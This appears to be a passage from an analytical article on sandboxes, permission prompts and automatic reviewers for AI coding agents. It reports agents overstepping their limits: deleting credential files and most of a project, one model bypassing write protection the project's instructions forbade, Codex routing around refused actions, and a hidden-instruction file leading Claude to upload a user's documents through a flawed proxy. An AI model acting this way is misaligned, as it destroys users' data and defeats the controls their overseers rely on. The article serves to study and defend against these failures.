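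Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked it in 937 cases (89%). The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may partly explain why so few refused. It explains less well why the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

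With fewer prompts, developers should have more attention for each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* first reported its sandbox's effect on prompts. OpenAI's figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | 84% fewer permission prompts in Anthropic's own use |
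| Cursor's sandbox | Agents stop 40% less often |
| An automatic reviewer at the edge of Codex's sandbox | Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often |
| YoloFS added to Claude Code | 0.4 interruptions per file task instead of 0.9 |

The first three figures come from the products' makers, and each counted something different, so the figures don't show which product interrupts least. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, the sandbox prevented most of the possible interruptions, because 9,280 actions stayed inside it and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

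Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests found a miss rate of 81%.

These reviewers judge the agent's actions, so they do little to protect against a hijacked package that runs during `npm test`. By default, Anthropic's reviewer also allows the agent to install any package already in the project's dependency list. An agent can edit that list without review, although the edit should appear in the reviewer's record when it judges the install command.

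### Do strict limits make people switch protection off?

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that too much friction makes users less safe. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who turn off Codex's sandbox completely, and a "sizable minority" inside OpenAI who let every command beginning with `python` run outside it. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules cover programs such as Python or Node.js, which can run any code.

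Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Gaps in the user's review of requests contributed to the misuse in 105 reports. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports, and the approval prompt hadn't made the command's effects clear in 31. Sandboxes that didn't suit the work contributed in 41, for example by blocking tests, builds or access to a graphics processor. One Cursor user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

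However, most of this evidence concerns prompts rather than limits themselves. A sandbox that blocks access to SSH keys causes no friction if the work never needs them. Users who turn off prompts may also still be paying attention. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Both companies published their figures while promoting automatic reviewers that replace prompts. The public reports can't show how often strict limits backfire, because people rarely report limits that work.

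A company can also remove the choice to grant exceptions. Anthropic's first version of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no program outside it had the authority to grant an exception. Some tasks fail under such a limit, as with Gemini and files outside the project.

There is fairly good evidence that frequent interruptions lead people to switch protection off, but only weak evidence that strict limits do so when they rarely interrupt anyone. A charting package that receives text and returns an image should never trigger a permission prompt, so denying it all other access would take almost none of the developer's attention. A database driver is more likely to cause trouble because it needs access that someone has to approve.

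### Actions nobody asked for

Limits also help when agents overstep with no attacker involved, but tests of attacks don't measure this benefit. Rashidi's figure of 17.1% for such behaviour comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents harmless tasks and found that their extra actions were often harmful. When a user asked for a folder to be tidied, three of four agents deleted `.env.old`, which held the only copy of some production credentials.

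The 17.1% rate is for Claude Code running GLM-4.6 on 76 pilot tasks, when the prompt omitted what the agent was allowed to do. With that information included, the rate was zero. The rate was higher in the main benchmark of 500 tasks, where Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs. The same model overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

OpenHands also completed about 75% of tasks, compared with 70% to 74% for the other three harnesses, so asking first seems to have prevented little useful work. But when Qu and colleagues calculated how often OpenHands overstepped, they left out runs that reached the time limit, so the comparison may miss some of the lost work.

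These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that would tempt an agent to overstep. *SNARE* (2026), which generates such tasks automatically, reports a rate of 19.51% across four agents and five models. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had newer models continue real coding sessions. Serious overstepping was rare on average, but the rate varied enormously with the situation. When the project's instructions forbade getting around a file's write protection, two of the three models stopped doing it, but Kimi K3 continued.

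A limit that the agent can't change would protect such a file whether or not the model follows instructions. A snapshot would have saved `.env.old`, but the limit wouldn't have, because the user had asked the agent to delete files from that folder.

### Engineering effort

Companies publish few figures on how much work it takes to build and maintain limits. Cursor spent about three months bringing its sandbox to macOS, Linux and Windows, building it differently for each system. On Linux, the slowest step was hiding the files users want to keep from the agent. On Windows, Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside a Linux subsystem, because the existing Windows sandboxing tools mostly suit browsers, not general developer tools. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new kind of access.

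Stronger isolation can also make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. When Claude Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, any start-up failure made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export activity logs, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

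Much of this effort is needed only once per product, but individual packages keep changing. No one appears to have measured how many hours a team spends writing and updating permissions for a project with several hundred dependencies.

### Writing the function instead

An agent can avoid a package's risks, and much of the work of confining it, by writing the function itself. A simple bar chart in SVG needs only a rectangle and a label for each month, which would probably take a few dozen lines of code. The project would then not need the charting package or its thirty dependencies, and would not be exposed if someone hijacked a later release. A reviewer could also read the whole function in the proposed change.

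However, nobody may read the function the agent writes, and no one outside the project will find or fix its bugs. For example, if the function inserts a customer's name into a chart label without removing special characters, the customer could put a script into the image. The maintainers of a widely used package have probably already run into this problem. If they find another one, they can release a fix and a public advisory, while the agent's function would get neither.

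Those fixes help only projects that install them, so losing them matters most to projects that update regularly. But updating also exposes a project to hijacked releases.

There seems to be no direct comparison between functions that agents write themselves and the packages those functions replace. Anthropic's experience with its sandboxes is related, but it concerns security software, which attackers test much harder than a chart function. According to Anthropic, the established isolation tools held up well, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed. The proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, so a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account there.

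Whether an agent should write its own code or use an established package depends on what the code does. An agent can reasonably write its own code to draw a bar chart, where mistakes are few and mostly visible. It should use an established package to check cryptographic signatures or read complicated files from strangers, because a home-made version can pass its tests and still be dangerous.

Per-package limits make the package more attractive. A confined charting package can use only the text it receives, whereas the agent's function would normally run with the reporting tool's full access, including the database password. The developer could confine the agent's function the same way, and would then mainly compare chart quality and maintenance work.
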